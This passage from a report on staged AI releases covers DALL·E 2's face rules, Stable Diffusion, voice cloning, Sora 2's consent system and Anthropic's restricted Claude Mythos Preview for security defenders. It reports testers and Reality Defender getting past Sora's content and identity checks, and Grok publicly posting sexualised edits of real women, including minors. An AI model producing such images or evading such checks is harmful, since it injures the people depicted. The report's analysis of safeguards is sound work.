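| Uploaded photographs | From June, refused pictures containing realistic faces | None |
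| Sharing | Until June, asked testers not to share photorealistic pictures with faces | None |

All but the last of these limits are examples of capability-limited deployment, but only the first changed what the model had learned. The filters on prompts, uploads and public figures ran on OpenAI's servers, so they would not have constrained anyone who stole the weights. The sharing rule was weaker still, because testers could make the pictures and had only promised not to share them.

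OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* mentions "advanced techniques" that prevent photorealistic pictures of real individuals' faces, but does not explain whether these techniques altered the model or checked its output.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company deliberately used a crude filter on the training data. It preferred to lose harmless pictures rather than keep harmful ones, because it could teach the model more later but could not easily make it forget. The filter removed about 5% of the data, and most of those pictures broke no rule. To test the method, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit or graphic content on request, but it also responded to "a ceo" almost exclusively with images of men.

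OpenAI traced this to the filter, which had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. It said the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filter may have been biased.

The remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Suppose half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures then show cats, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. For real data, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate the probability $p$ that a given picture came from the unfiltered collection rather than the filtered one, and gave that picture the weight

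$$\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A picture with $p = 0.8$ therefore counts four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" each differed from the original by about 1%. Removing one subject had changed how often others appeared, which OpenAI discovered only by comparing the two versions.

### From 400 testers to open access

The preview took place in steps, and the rules on faces changed along the way.

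| 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 | Rule on faces |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 400 people, for non-commercial purposes | No sharing of photorealistic faces |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more each week | Unchanged |
| 21 June | Unchanged | Testers may share realistic faces of invented people |
| 20 July | A further 1 million people, by invitation | Unchanged |
| 19 September | Unchanged | Users may upload photographs of real people who consent |
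| 28 September | Anyone who signs up | Unchanged |
| 3 November | Other companies' software, through an API | Unchanged |

In February, 23 outside researchers looked for flaws in DALL·E 2, and one of their main suggestions was to begin with trusted users only. OpenAI accepted the suggestion, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). The 400 trusted users were employees, board members and hand-picked academics and artists. Miles Brundage, who then led OpenAI's policy research, told Vox that contact with real users reveals problems nobody can predict. He also said that some researchers wanted the system released because they saw others catching up.

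By 18 May the testers had made over 3 million pictures. In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) gave the lessons from this use and the improved filters as reasons for admitting more people. Automated checks and other reports had flagged under 0.05% of the pictures that users downloaded or shared, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. The Decoder calculated that this meant about 450 pictures in three million, but the true number was lower because the percentage applies only to downloaded and shared pictures. The violation rate is also a weak guide to how the public would behave, since OpenAI had chosen many of the testers because it trusted them, and they stood to lose their accounts.

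Jang said OpenAI barred users from sharing realistic faces because it was still studying the biases the model had learned. The Decoder instead reported that OpenAI feared fraud involving fake images of celebrities and politicians. The June email that allowed users to share realistic faces of invented people fits The Decoder's account better, because OpenAI credited the change to two new safeguards against deception. Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* reported that the system now rejected uploaded faces and refused to depict any public figure, where it had previously blocked only political ones.

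The July expansion let users sell their pictures and introduced paid credits, so OpenAI now also had a commercial interest in growth. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) cited more accurate filters, the blocks on real faces and continued monitoring. The company had also begun adjusting prompts about unspecified people, such as "firefighter", so that the people shown were more varied. After this change, users in OpenAI's internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the results included people of diverse backgrounds.

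The September change on uploads was the largest reversal. In an email partly printed by Gizmodo (2022), OpenAI said new detection methods had reduced the potential for harm, and it cited people who missed the feature, including a reconstructive surgeon who had used it to show patients possible results. Nine days later, OpenAI dropped the waiting list (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator*, 2022). By then, more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million pictures a day, and the company again gave stronger filters as its reason for the change (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). When the API opened in November, 3 million people were making 4 million pictures a day (OpenAI, *DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022).

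OpenAI has a better record of learning between stages with DALL·E 2 than with GPT-2. It found specific faults, changed the system and tied each relaxation to a safeguard. Outsiders could not check whether the safeguards worked, because OpenAI published hardly any error rates for them.

### A rival without the limits

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August, between the July and September steps and a little over four months after the DALL·E 2 preview began. Anyone with a good enough graphics card could download the model and run it at home. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison considered the release of the weights the crucial difference from DALL·E.

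Stability AI had also planned a staged release, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared, according to Solaiman. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* had already offered the weights to researchers who asked, and promised a public release soon. 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code* reported that the developers had restricted the files to academic research to prevent misuse. By 18 August, just over a thousand researchers had access, which they had received only the week before, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The leak therefore probably brought public access forward by less than two weeks.

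The leak shows how a staged release can fail, but it does little to explain why DALL·E 2's limits lost value, because Stability AI planned to give the model away anyway. The company's licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that they could "readily" adjust the built-in safety filter. ETCentric noted that the system had no filter against pictures of public figures. ActuIA reported that users of the forum 4chan were already making nude images with the leaked copy before the official release.

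After Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022, people could make fake photographs of celebrities without having to get past OpenAI's filters. OpenAI kept its general block on public figures for nearly three years, until March 2025, but for all except the first few months people could download a model that had no such block. Stable Diffusion was already in heavy use shortly before its release, when a little over 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. At the end of September, DALL·E 2's 1.5 million users were making just over 2 million a day.

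The limits still had some value because anyone with an email address could use DALL·E 2, while running a model at home took equipment, some patience and the knowledge that it existed. A block on the easiest service stops people who would misuse it on a whim and keeps that service from contributing to the harm, but it does little to stop a determined abuser. Four weeks after Stable Diffusion came out, OpenAI let users upload real faces again. In its email, OpenAI credited better safeguards and did not mention Stable Diffusion, but given the timing, competition probably played a part.

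Stability AI could not reverse its decision. It added protections in July 2023, but Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* points out that users could remove them or keep using older versions. People also trained variants to depict particular individuals using LoRA, a technique that adapts a model with little computation by adding a small set of new weights. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes on Demand* summarises a study of thousands of such models on two public websites. Women were the targets of 96% of the deepfake models, and many of the models showed signs of being intended for non-consensual intimate images, which the websites' terms forbade.

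### Rules on real people after 2022

OpenAI's limits moved from broad bans to narrower checks. For DALL·E 3, in 2023, it even partly relaxed its filtering of training data, the one limit that had lowered the model's ability. It loosened the general filters on sexual and violent images and applied stricter ones to particular kinds, such as graphic sexualisation. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this allowed more training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

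In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built on its GPT-4o model, and stopped blocking images of adult public figures, though they could opt out. It still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors, along with erotic, hateful and violent material. OpenAI argued that the change would help education, history, satire and political speech, in a passage Willison quotes in *Introducing 4o image generation*. Jang, who by then led model behaviour at OpenAI, described the new policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* as a shift from blanket refusals to preventing real-world harm. The Decoder noted that competitors such as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, imposed fewer restrictions and might be putting pressure on OpenAI.

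This policy is defensible, since a ban on all public figures also bans every political cartoon, but it relies more on the checks. OpenAI has acknowledged that the greater realism of ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, could make deepfakes more convincing without safeguards. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) reports tests using prompts written to break all kinds of rules, not only those on real people. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 pictures broke a rule, and the checks on prompts and pictures together caught 658 of them. In a slower mode that reasons before drawing, 464 of 6,944 pictures broke a rule, and the checks caught 406. The slower mode broke rules far less often, but the checks missed about one in eight of its violations, compared with one in 25 in the standard mode. OpenAI also adds an invisible watermark, which may help to identify a fake afterwards but does not prevent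 anyone from making it.

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 again restricted uploads of photorealistic people in 2025. But in July 2026, Meta's Muse Image model let users put any adult with a public Instagram account into a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that these people received no notice and had to opt out. OpenAI had asked celebrities to opt out in 2025, but Meta's requirement also covered ordinary people, who might never learn that the feature existed.

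The most serious case involved Grok, the xAI chatbot built into Musk's social network X. Around the start of 2026, users replied to photographs that women had posted and asked Grok to show the women in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the resulting images publicly under the original photographs. Some of the images showed minors. After an international outcry, xAI first limited the feature on X to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

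### Preparation or postponement

Most of the preparation in 2022 took place inside OpenAI, which improved its filters and discovered that its training data filter was removing images of women. The public had much less chance to prepare, because restricting fidelity protects people from convincing fakes but also hides how convincing the fakes have become. From April to June, the sharing rule kept the model's realistic faces out of sight, so people saw pictures like a Shiba Inu in a beret and a sea otter in the style of Vermeer. Outsiders could try DALL·E Mini, a volunteer project that was not part of OpenAI's staged release, but its pictures were much cruder. People had two months between the June email and Stable Diffusion's release to see how good the invented faces were.

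The preview may have shortened the time available. In its risk document, quoted by Vox, OpenAI warned that showing what the technology could do might lead others to invest more in it. Stability AI's launch announcement lists DALL·E 2 among the models it drew insights from. However, Stable Diffusion was based mainly on its developers' earlier research and might well have appeared on the same date anyway.

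The limits seem to have led to little preparation outside OpenAI, but to have postponed the company's own contribution to the harm, which could have been large. Grok's users could have downloaded a model capable of sexualised deepfakes at any time since August 2022, but the flood of such pictures on X came when a large company let users make them by replying to the victim's photograph. A block on real people's likenesses can therefore prevent harm long after the capability becomes widely available, but only while the company keeps the block in place.

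## Voice Engine and Sora, 2024 to 2026: cloned voices and videos of real people

OpenAI again had to decide how to handle real people's likenesses when its models became able to imitate voices and make video. It withheld its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, and asked banks, lawmakers and the public to prepare first. It released its video generator, Sora, with limits on showing real people, and argued that an early release would help society prepare.

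### A voice from 15 seconds of sound

Voice Engine reads text aloud in a person's voice, given a single 15-second recording of that person. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model learned how different speakers would say a given text by training on recordings paired with transcripts. It needs no extra training to copy a new speaker. Like GLIDE, it is a diffusion model, but it produces sound instead of pictures.

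OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and first used it in products that did not let users clone voices. ChatGPT's voice mode (September 2023) and a text-to-speech API (November 2023) offered only preset voices, which OpenAI made with professional actors. This was a precise form of capability-limited deployment, because it removed the dangerous function and most users lost very little. Willison (2024), who had built a tool on the API, was surprised to learn that each of the API's six voices came from just 15 seconds of recording.

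OpenAI showed Voice Engine's voice cloning on 29 March 2024. It had been testing the tool privately with a small group of partners since late 2023. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) names five of them, including the video company HeyGen, which translated people's speech into other languages in their own voices, and a neuroscience institute in Rhode Island. Doctors at the institute restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had made for a school project.

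The partners had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not build tools that let individual users clone voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored use. It thought a wide release would also need a check that speakers were knowingly adding their voices and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

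OpenAI did not promise a wide release. It asked for four changes in society, whether or not it ever released the model:

- banks and others should stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity
- governments should explore ways to protect people's voices
- the public should learn what AI can do, including that it can deceive
- developers should speed up work on tracing where sound and video come from

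### Did anyone make the changes?

The request to banks was the most specific, so it is the easiest to check. Some banks let customers identify themselves over the phone by speaking a phrase, which a good voice clone can imitate. A Vice journalist had already shown the danger in February 2023, when he used a cloned voice to get into his own account at Lloyds, a British bank. In July 2025, nearly 16 months after the March 2024 preview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint to authorize large transfers, and called this crazy. So at least some banks had not acted, despite a public warning and a tool on the market that could already defeat voice authentication.

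Lawmakers did more, but the preview had little to do with it. Tennessee's governor signed a law protecting people's voices from AI imitation eight days before the preview. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that faked President Biden's voice. Within three weeks, the Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* mentions the ruling alongside OpenAI's launch. In this case, actual misuse of an inferior, cheap tool prompted a regulator to act faster than any demonstration did.

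OpenAI had also been showing an early version to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023. That may have helped in ways that were never made public. But a preview with no release date gives institutions no deadline, and a bank that expected OpenAI not to release the model had one less reason to act quickly.

### How OpenAI came to sell voice cloning

OpenAI never offered Voice Engine's cloning to the general public. More than a year after the preview, BGR found that only a short list of partners could use it. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to Custom Voices, a service limited to eligible business customers. Newer models now produce the speech, so these customers get voice cloning but not the original Voice Engine.

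By October 2026 the service had one of the two safeguards OpenAI had called for in 2024. A customer must upload two recordings by the same person. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence agreeing that OpenAI may make a synthetic version of their voice. The second is the sample to copy, at most 60 seconds long. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, the system rejects recordings by different speakers, and each organisation can make at most 20 of these voices. The guide does not describe the other safeguard, a no-go list.

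Any API customer can also create a voice by describing it, for example as a warm adult voice with an American accent. OpenAI forbids descriptions that ask for a named person or a child. This approach again separates the useful function from the dangerous one, since most companies that want a distinctive voice do not need a particular person's.

When Slator and other outlets covered Voice Engine, several start-ups already sold voice cloning, some of it to anyone (Fortune, 2024). The best known was ElevenLabs, whose tool the Vice journalist had used on his bank. People could also download cloning models. In late 2023 the start-up Coqui had published XTTS-v2, which needed a six-second sample, and another model, OpenVoice, became free for commercial use in April 2024. By 2026 xAI let customers clone a voice from a clip of up to two minutes.

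OpenAI's restraint therefore did little to limit access to voice cloning. It may have limited access to the best clones for a while, and it kept cloning out of ChatGPT, the product that casual pranksters were most likely to be using already.

### Microsoft withholds a voice and a face

Microsoft researchers announced two comparable systems in the same months and released neither. One of them, VALL-E 2, from June 2024, clones voices. Its predecessor, VALL-E, needed only a three-second recording to do this. Both versions use a codec, a program that compresses sound into a sequence of numbered codes, and a language model that predicts the next codes from the text and the recording, much as GPT-2 predicted words. VALL-E sometimes got stuck repeating the same codes. VALL-E 2 changes how it selects the next code when it detects too much repetition.

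Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VALL-E 2*, reported "human parity". They limited this claim to two standard collections of recordings, on which the synthetic speech scored better than the real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. They called VALL-E 2 purely a research project, with no plans for a product or public access, and warned that people could use it to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. They recommended that any use on strangers' voices include a way for speakers to give approval and a model to detect the synthetic speech.

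VASA-1, from April 2024, takes one photograph of a person and a recording of speech and produces a video of that person talking, with matching lip and head movements and facial expressions. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *VASA-1*, ran it at up to 40 frames a second on a single consumer graphics card with a starting delay of 0.17 seconds, which is fast enough for a live video call. They tested it on portraits of people who did not exist.

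Microsoft said it would not offer a demo, an API, a product or more technical details until it was certain that people would use the technology responsibly and in line with proper regulations. BGR's *Microsoft VASA-1 AI Turns Photos Into Lifelike Talking Videos, And It's Insane* also quotes the researchers' reassurance that the videos still had "identifiable artifacts" and that measurements showed a gap between them and real footage.

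The measurements show a gap between VASA-1's videos and real ones, though not on every measure. On a standard score that compares the statistics of generated and real video, where lower is better, real clips scored 29, VASA-1 scored 106 and the best earlier system scored 210. VASA-1's heads moved about 78% as much as real speakers' heads in one collection of videos and 60% as much in another. But its lips matched the sound better than real lips did, as measured by software, because the researchers had set the model to follow the sound closely. The remaining visible faults included skin texture that did not move with the face, and hair and clothing that the model did not handle separately.

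It is unclear how much these faults protected anyone. They could help an expert with time to study a clip, but Biometric Update thought most casual viewers would never question many of the demonstration videos. TechSpot objected that Microsoft pointed to the faults while continuing to improve the system. Microsoft's researchers later extended the method to three-dimensional heads that can be viewed from any angle.

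The deeper problem is that the faults make the technology less worrying, so they support releasing it at least as well as withholding it. Once they disappear, so does that reassurance, leaving only the promise to wait for certainty about responsible use, which no developer can ever have. The year before, according to The Stack, Meta had withheld a speech model until synthetic speech became easier to detect. That condition was more practical because an outsider can at least test whether a detector works.

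The value of withholding VASA-1 also depended on whether other teams could build something similar, and the paper suggests they could. Xu and colleagues trained its two main parts in about ten days on a workstation with four graphics cards. One of their two training datasets was public, and a version of the motion model trained on a tenth of the clips still beat earlier systems in most respects. In November 2024 another team described a system for the same task in *JoyVASA* (2024) and published its code. Its videos may not have been as good, but anyone with the skill to run the code could use it to make a photograph talk.

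In autumn 2025 Microsoft used VASA-1 in an experimental feature of its Copilot assistant, but only with about 40 stylised faces of its own, a limit much like OpenAI's preset voices. A few weeks earlier, however, it had published the weights of VibeVoice, a speech model that could imitate voices, although it had withheld another voice-cloning model 14 months before. It removed the VibeVoice code in early September after finding that people were using it in unintended ways, but copies stayed in circulation.

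### Sora before the app

In February 2024, OpenAI first showed Sora, a model that made short, realistic videos from written descriptions. Only testers and selected artists could use it. Over the next nine months, more than 300 users in over 60 countries sent it more than 500,000 requests, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI compared this first model to GPT-1, the predecessor of GPT-2, because it was the first time video generation had seemed to work.

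Testers outside OpenAI also examined more than 15,000 videos and images from September to December, looking for weaknesses. They found that some kinds of wording weakened the block on sexual content, and that the checks on uploaded pictures of people had gaps. OpenAI strengthened its filters in response. It also learned from the trial that visible watermarks got in the way of artists' work, and decided to let paying users download videos without them.

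In November, some of the artists in the small group opened their access to the public for about three hours before OpenAI shut it off. They objected to what they saw as unpaid publicity work.

OpenAI released a faster version of Sora to paying ChatGPT users on 9 December 2024, but not in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. By then Runway, Luma and the Chinese company Kuaishou already offered public video generators. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) reverses the argument for Voice Engine. It says the company is releasing the technology now "to give society time" to explore it and to develop norms and safeguards together.

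The main limit was that only a small test group could upload pictures or videos of real people, a restriction covered in AP's *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). The system also removed the names of public figures from prompts. In OpenAI's own test of about 200 requests for nudity or suggestive content, the checks stopped 97.6% and let about five through.

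### Consent as a feature

Sora 2 came out on 30 September 2025 with more realistic movement and matching sound, including speech. OpenAI released it in an iPhone app where people could share videos in a feed and remix each other's. The app was invitation-only at first, but it had 100,000 downloads on its first day and later passed a million, reportedly faster than ChatGPT had, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026).

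Sora 2 could imitate both a face and a voice, so OpenAI made consent part of the app. A person could register their own likeness, which the app first called a "cameo" and later a "character", and choose who could use it. They could see and delete any video that included it, even other people's drafts, and withdraw permission at any time. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says the system was supposed to block videos of all other real people, along with uploaded photographs of realistic-looking people. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised a visible mark on every video at launch, and hidden data about its origin in C2PA, a common industry format.

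This was better than a general ban on faces. It let people put themselves and their friends into absurd scenes, a harmless use they clearly enjoyed, and gave the decision to the person with the most to lose. But it depended on the system identifying who was registering a likeness and who appeared in each video.

In its published tests, OpenAI ran thousands of hostile prompts through the checks and measured how many unsafe videos they caught. They caught 98.4% of the videos that used a real person's likeness in sexual content and 95.1% of the violent ones. The results include no figure for how often someone could register as another person, or get a video of a public figure who had not agreed.

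### The first weeks of Sora 2

Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported that within 24 hours of the launch it had bypassed the identity check and registered the likenesses of well-known executives and entertainers who had not taken part. The company benefits from showing that fakes are easy to make, but the check was meant to prevent exactly this kind of registration. Websites that removed the visible watermarks appeared within days.

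Consent raised other problems even when the identity check worked. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in the University of Miami's law review, recounts that the boxer and internet celebrity Jake Paul presented himself as the first celebrity to offer his cameo. Other people agreed to appear and then disliked what strangers made them say. Within a week, OpenAI let users attach written conditions to their cameos, such as no political commentary or a ban on a certain word, according to *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama*. OpenAI was also working on a clearer watermark.

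Dead people cannot register their likeness or refuse its use. OpenAI blocked videos of living public figures but allowed videos of historical ones, and users soon made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In mid-October OpenAI stopped videos of King at his estate's request and said that representatives of other recently dead public figures could ask for the same. Zelda Williams, the actor Robin Williams's daughter, had asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. An opt-out leaves grieving families to object after the videos have been made.

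The block on living people did not always work either. Sora 2 generated the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in, and he complained through the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies published a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its protections. Less famous people would have found it harder to get such a statement, and American law was little help to some of them because, as *Forgiveness Before Permission* points out, not every state recognises a right to control the commercial use of one's own likeness.

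The rules then became looser again, as they had with DALL·E 2.

| Release or change | Real people | Visible mark |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | A small test group could upload pictures of people | On by default, but paying users could download without it |
| September 2025 | People could appear only if they registered, apart from historical figures | On every video at launch |
| March 2026 | Users could upload photographs of people who, they declared, had consented | On "many" videos, and on all shared videos made from such photographs |

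The March change, announced in OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), replaced the subject's own consent with the uploader's statement that the subject had consented. OpenAI applied stricter content filters to these videos than to those made with registered likenesses, which would have limited what someone could make by falsely declaring consent. They could still have put a person into an innocent-looking scene that never happened, which is enough for many kinds of deception.

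### The end of Sora, and a possible return

OpenAI announced the next day that it was closing Sora, so nobody learned much about how the looser rule worked. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power, of which Sora used a lot. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), a spokesperson said the research team would work on simulating the physical world for robots. Interest had already faded, and by January the app had dropped out of the top 100 in the American App Store.

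The app and website closed on 26 April, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the API. AP (2026) recalled the alarm the app had caused in Hollywood and elsewhere, but OpenAI's stated reasons were commercial, so the closure is little evidence of whether the company thought its safeguards had failed. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, also reported the end of a $1 billion deal with Disney. Civil-society critics complained that people already harmed by the videos still had no redress. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company was considering bringing the model back. Google and xAI had kept their own video models going in the meantime.

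### Waiting for society or releasing with limits

Sora 2 revealed far more about what goes wrong than Voice Engine did. Voice Engine's vetted partners, like the first testers of DALL·E 2, could not show how the general public would use the tool. Sora's users exposed weak points within days, and OpenAI changed its rules on depicting dead people, the controls on registered likenesses and the protections for people who had not opted in. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment is meant to produce this kind of learning.

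If Reality Defender could defeat the identity check in a day, a few specialists with a week of early access could probably have done the same and reported it privately before the public launch. The dispute over videos of dead people was also foreseeable, since OpenAI had decided in advance to allow historical figures. OpenAI could have learned some of what it learned from the public without involving King's family.

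A public release teaches more people what to expect. Millions of people saw Sora's videos, while most people knew Voice Engine from a few clips on a web page, if at all. The visible marks on Sora's videos make the public's first experience safer, but viewers who get used to seeing them may be more likely to trust a fake without one.

Withholding voice cloning lost OpenAI less business than withholding videos of real people would have. The company could still sell speech in preset voices, losing only the customers who wanted a particular person's voice. A video generator that could not show recognisable people would still have been useful, as Sora was in December 2024, but the social app depended on its users' own faces. This commercial difference probably explains more of the contrast between the two strategies than any difference in danger. Cloned voices and videos of real people can both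 be used for fraud, and Sora 2 could also reproduce a person's voice.

The policy OpenAI eventually adopted for Custom Voices is more promising. OpenAI withheld voice cloning until it had a spoken consent check, then sold cloning to customers it had approved. It could build the check itself, whereas it could only ask banks to change their security, and Microsoft could only wait for certainty it could never have. The policy still excludes people who need a cloned voice but aren't eligible customers, and it doesn't affect other companies' tools. But it gives the developer a specific task to finish before the next stage and outsiders a specific safeguard to test.

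## Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026: access for defenders first

Early access is more useful for software flaws than for cloned voices, because a single repair can protect millions of people. If Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, criminals who later get a better hacking tool can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the update. Defenders who get the tool first can therefore use the time to find and fix flaws. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, acted on this reasoning in April 2026, when it gave a new model called Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and withheld it from the public.

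### What defenders can do with a head start

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider crash it, steal data or take over the machine. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses the flaw. Developers fix the flaw by writing a patch, which users then install. Attackers and defenders both have to find the flaw first, so a model that finds flaws can help either side.

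*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a flaw that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could send a start number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and the stretch then counted as starting both before and after the missing data. OpenBSD deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

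Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could have crashed it this way, and the flaw had gone unfixed for 27 years. The search that found it took about a thousand runs of the model and cost under $20,000. OpenBSD's developers have since patched it, so an attacker with an equally good model can't use it against an updated machine.

Fuzzers, which feed random input to software and watch for crashes, are a precedent for expecting defenders to benefit more than attackers. When fuzzers were first used on a large scale, people worried that they would help attackers. They did, but they are now also a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models in the long run, after a difficult period. The comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer only finds crashes, while Mythos Preview can also build the exploit.

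Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixed. The researchers gave Mythos Preview only the public catalogue number of a known flaw and the record of the code change that fixed it, and the model built working exploits without further help. Each exploit used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Every patch therefore starts a second race, between attackers and the users who have not yet updated. Releasing many patches at once could leave users who update slowly less safe for a while.

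### The decision and the partners

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model's hacking ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, not from training specifically for hacking. In a few weeks, staff had used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that the 244-page model card, a technical description of the model, was the first Anthropic had published without also selling the model.

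The company was most worried about Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability one of the main reasons for the careful rollout. The model could turn separate flaws into the components of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to give selected organisations access to the model instead of releasing it generally. Eleven launch partners would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

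Anthropic did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted the public to be able to use equally capable models eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block dangerous output. It planned to try those safeguards first on a weaker Claude Opus model, where a failure would do less damage. This plan is close to staged release in the older sense, used here to test safeguards.

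In April Anthropic wrote only that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic also added about 150 organisations to the project. They were based in more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Later in June, it released a public version of the model with added safeguards, and a US government order interrupted access to the restricted version.

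### How large the jump was

In June, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reaches one verdict on the model's skill at finding flaws and a different one on its skill at exploiting them.

Epoch combined about fifteen tests of exploiting flaws into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If the best models from other developers had kept to the trend, they would have reached the same level around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using the whole interval. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months from June is a little later but broadly compatible.

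Anthropic's own tests suggest a similar kind of jump. Its researchers asked the older Claude Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in part of Firefox into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, so these were not complete attacks on a real user.

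In another test, the researchers ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-point scale. Opus 4.6 got beyond grade two once. Mythos Preview reached grade five, full control of the program's execution, on ten targets.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up in a field that was already moving fast. The institute also found that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

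Some sceptics argued that the restriction was unnecessary because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good and its launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch found two reasons why the models had looked equal. Some early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the partners received a much stronger version. Many of the tests were also too easy to show which model was better, because both could score near the maximum.

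Two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, later showed a gap between the models, and Epoch put GPT-5.5 only about three months ahead of trend, with an interval of one to five months. Anthropic had supported the development of both tests, so the results call for some caution. But the AI Security Institute also found a gap on simulated networks that Anthropic did not design. In one of them, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it.

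The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded, and the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Spending on the search also rose sharply, so an older model might have produced much of the increase with the same budget.

Older models were already finding flaws. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source code. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found 22 in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview, about twelve times as many, but nobody held the effort constant between the two searches.

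The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, is a good test because experts and AI tools had already searched it heavily for flaws. Only one of Mythos Preview's five reports on it described a real vulnerability, which was of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in this area was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

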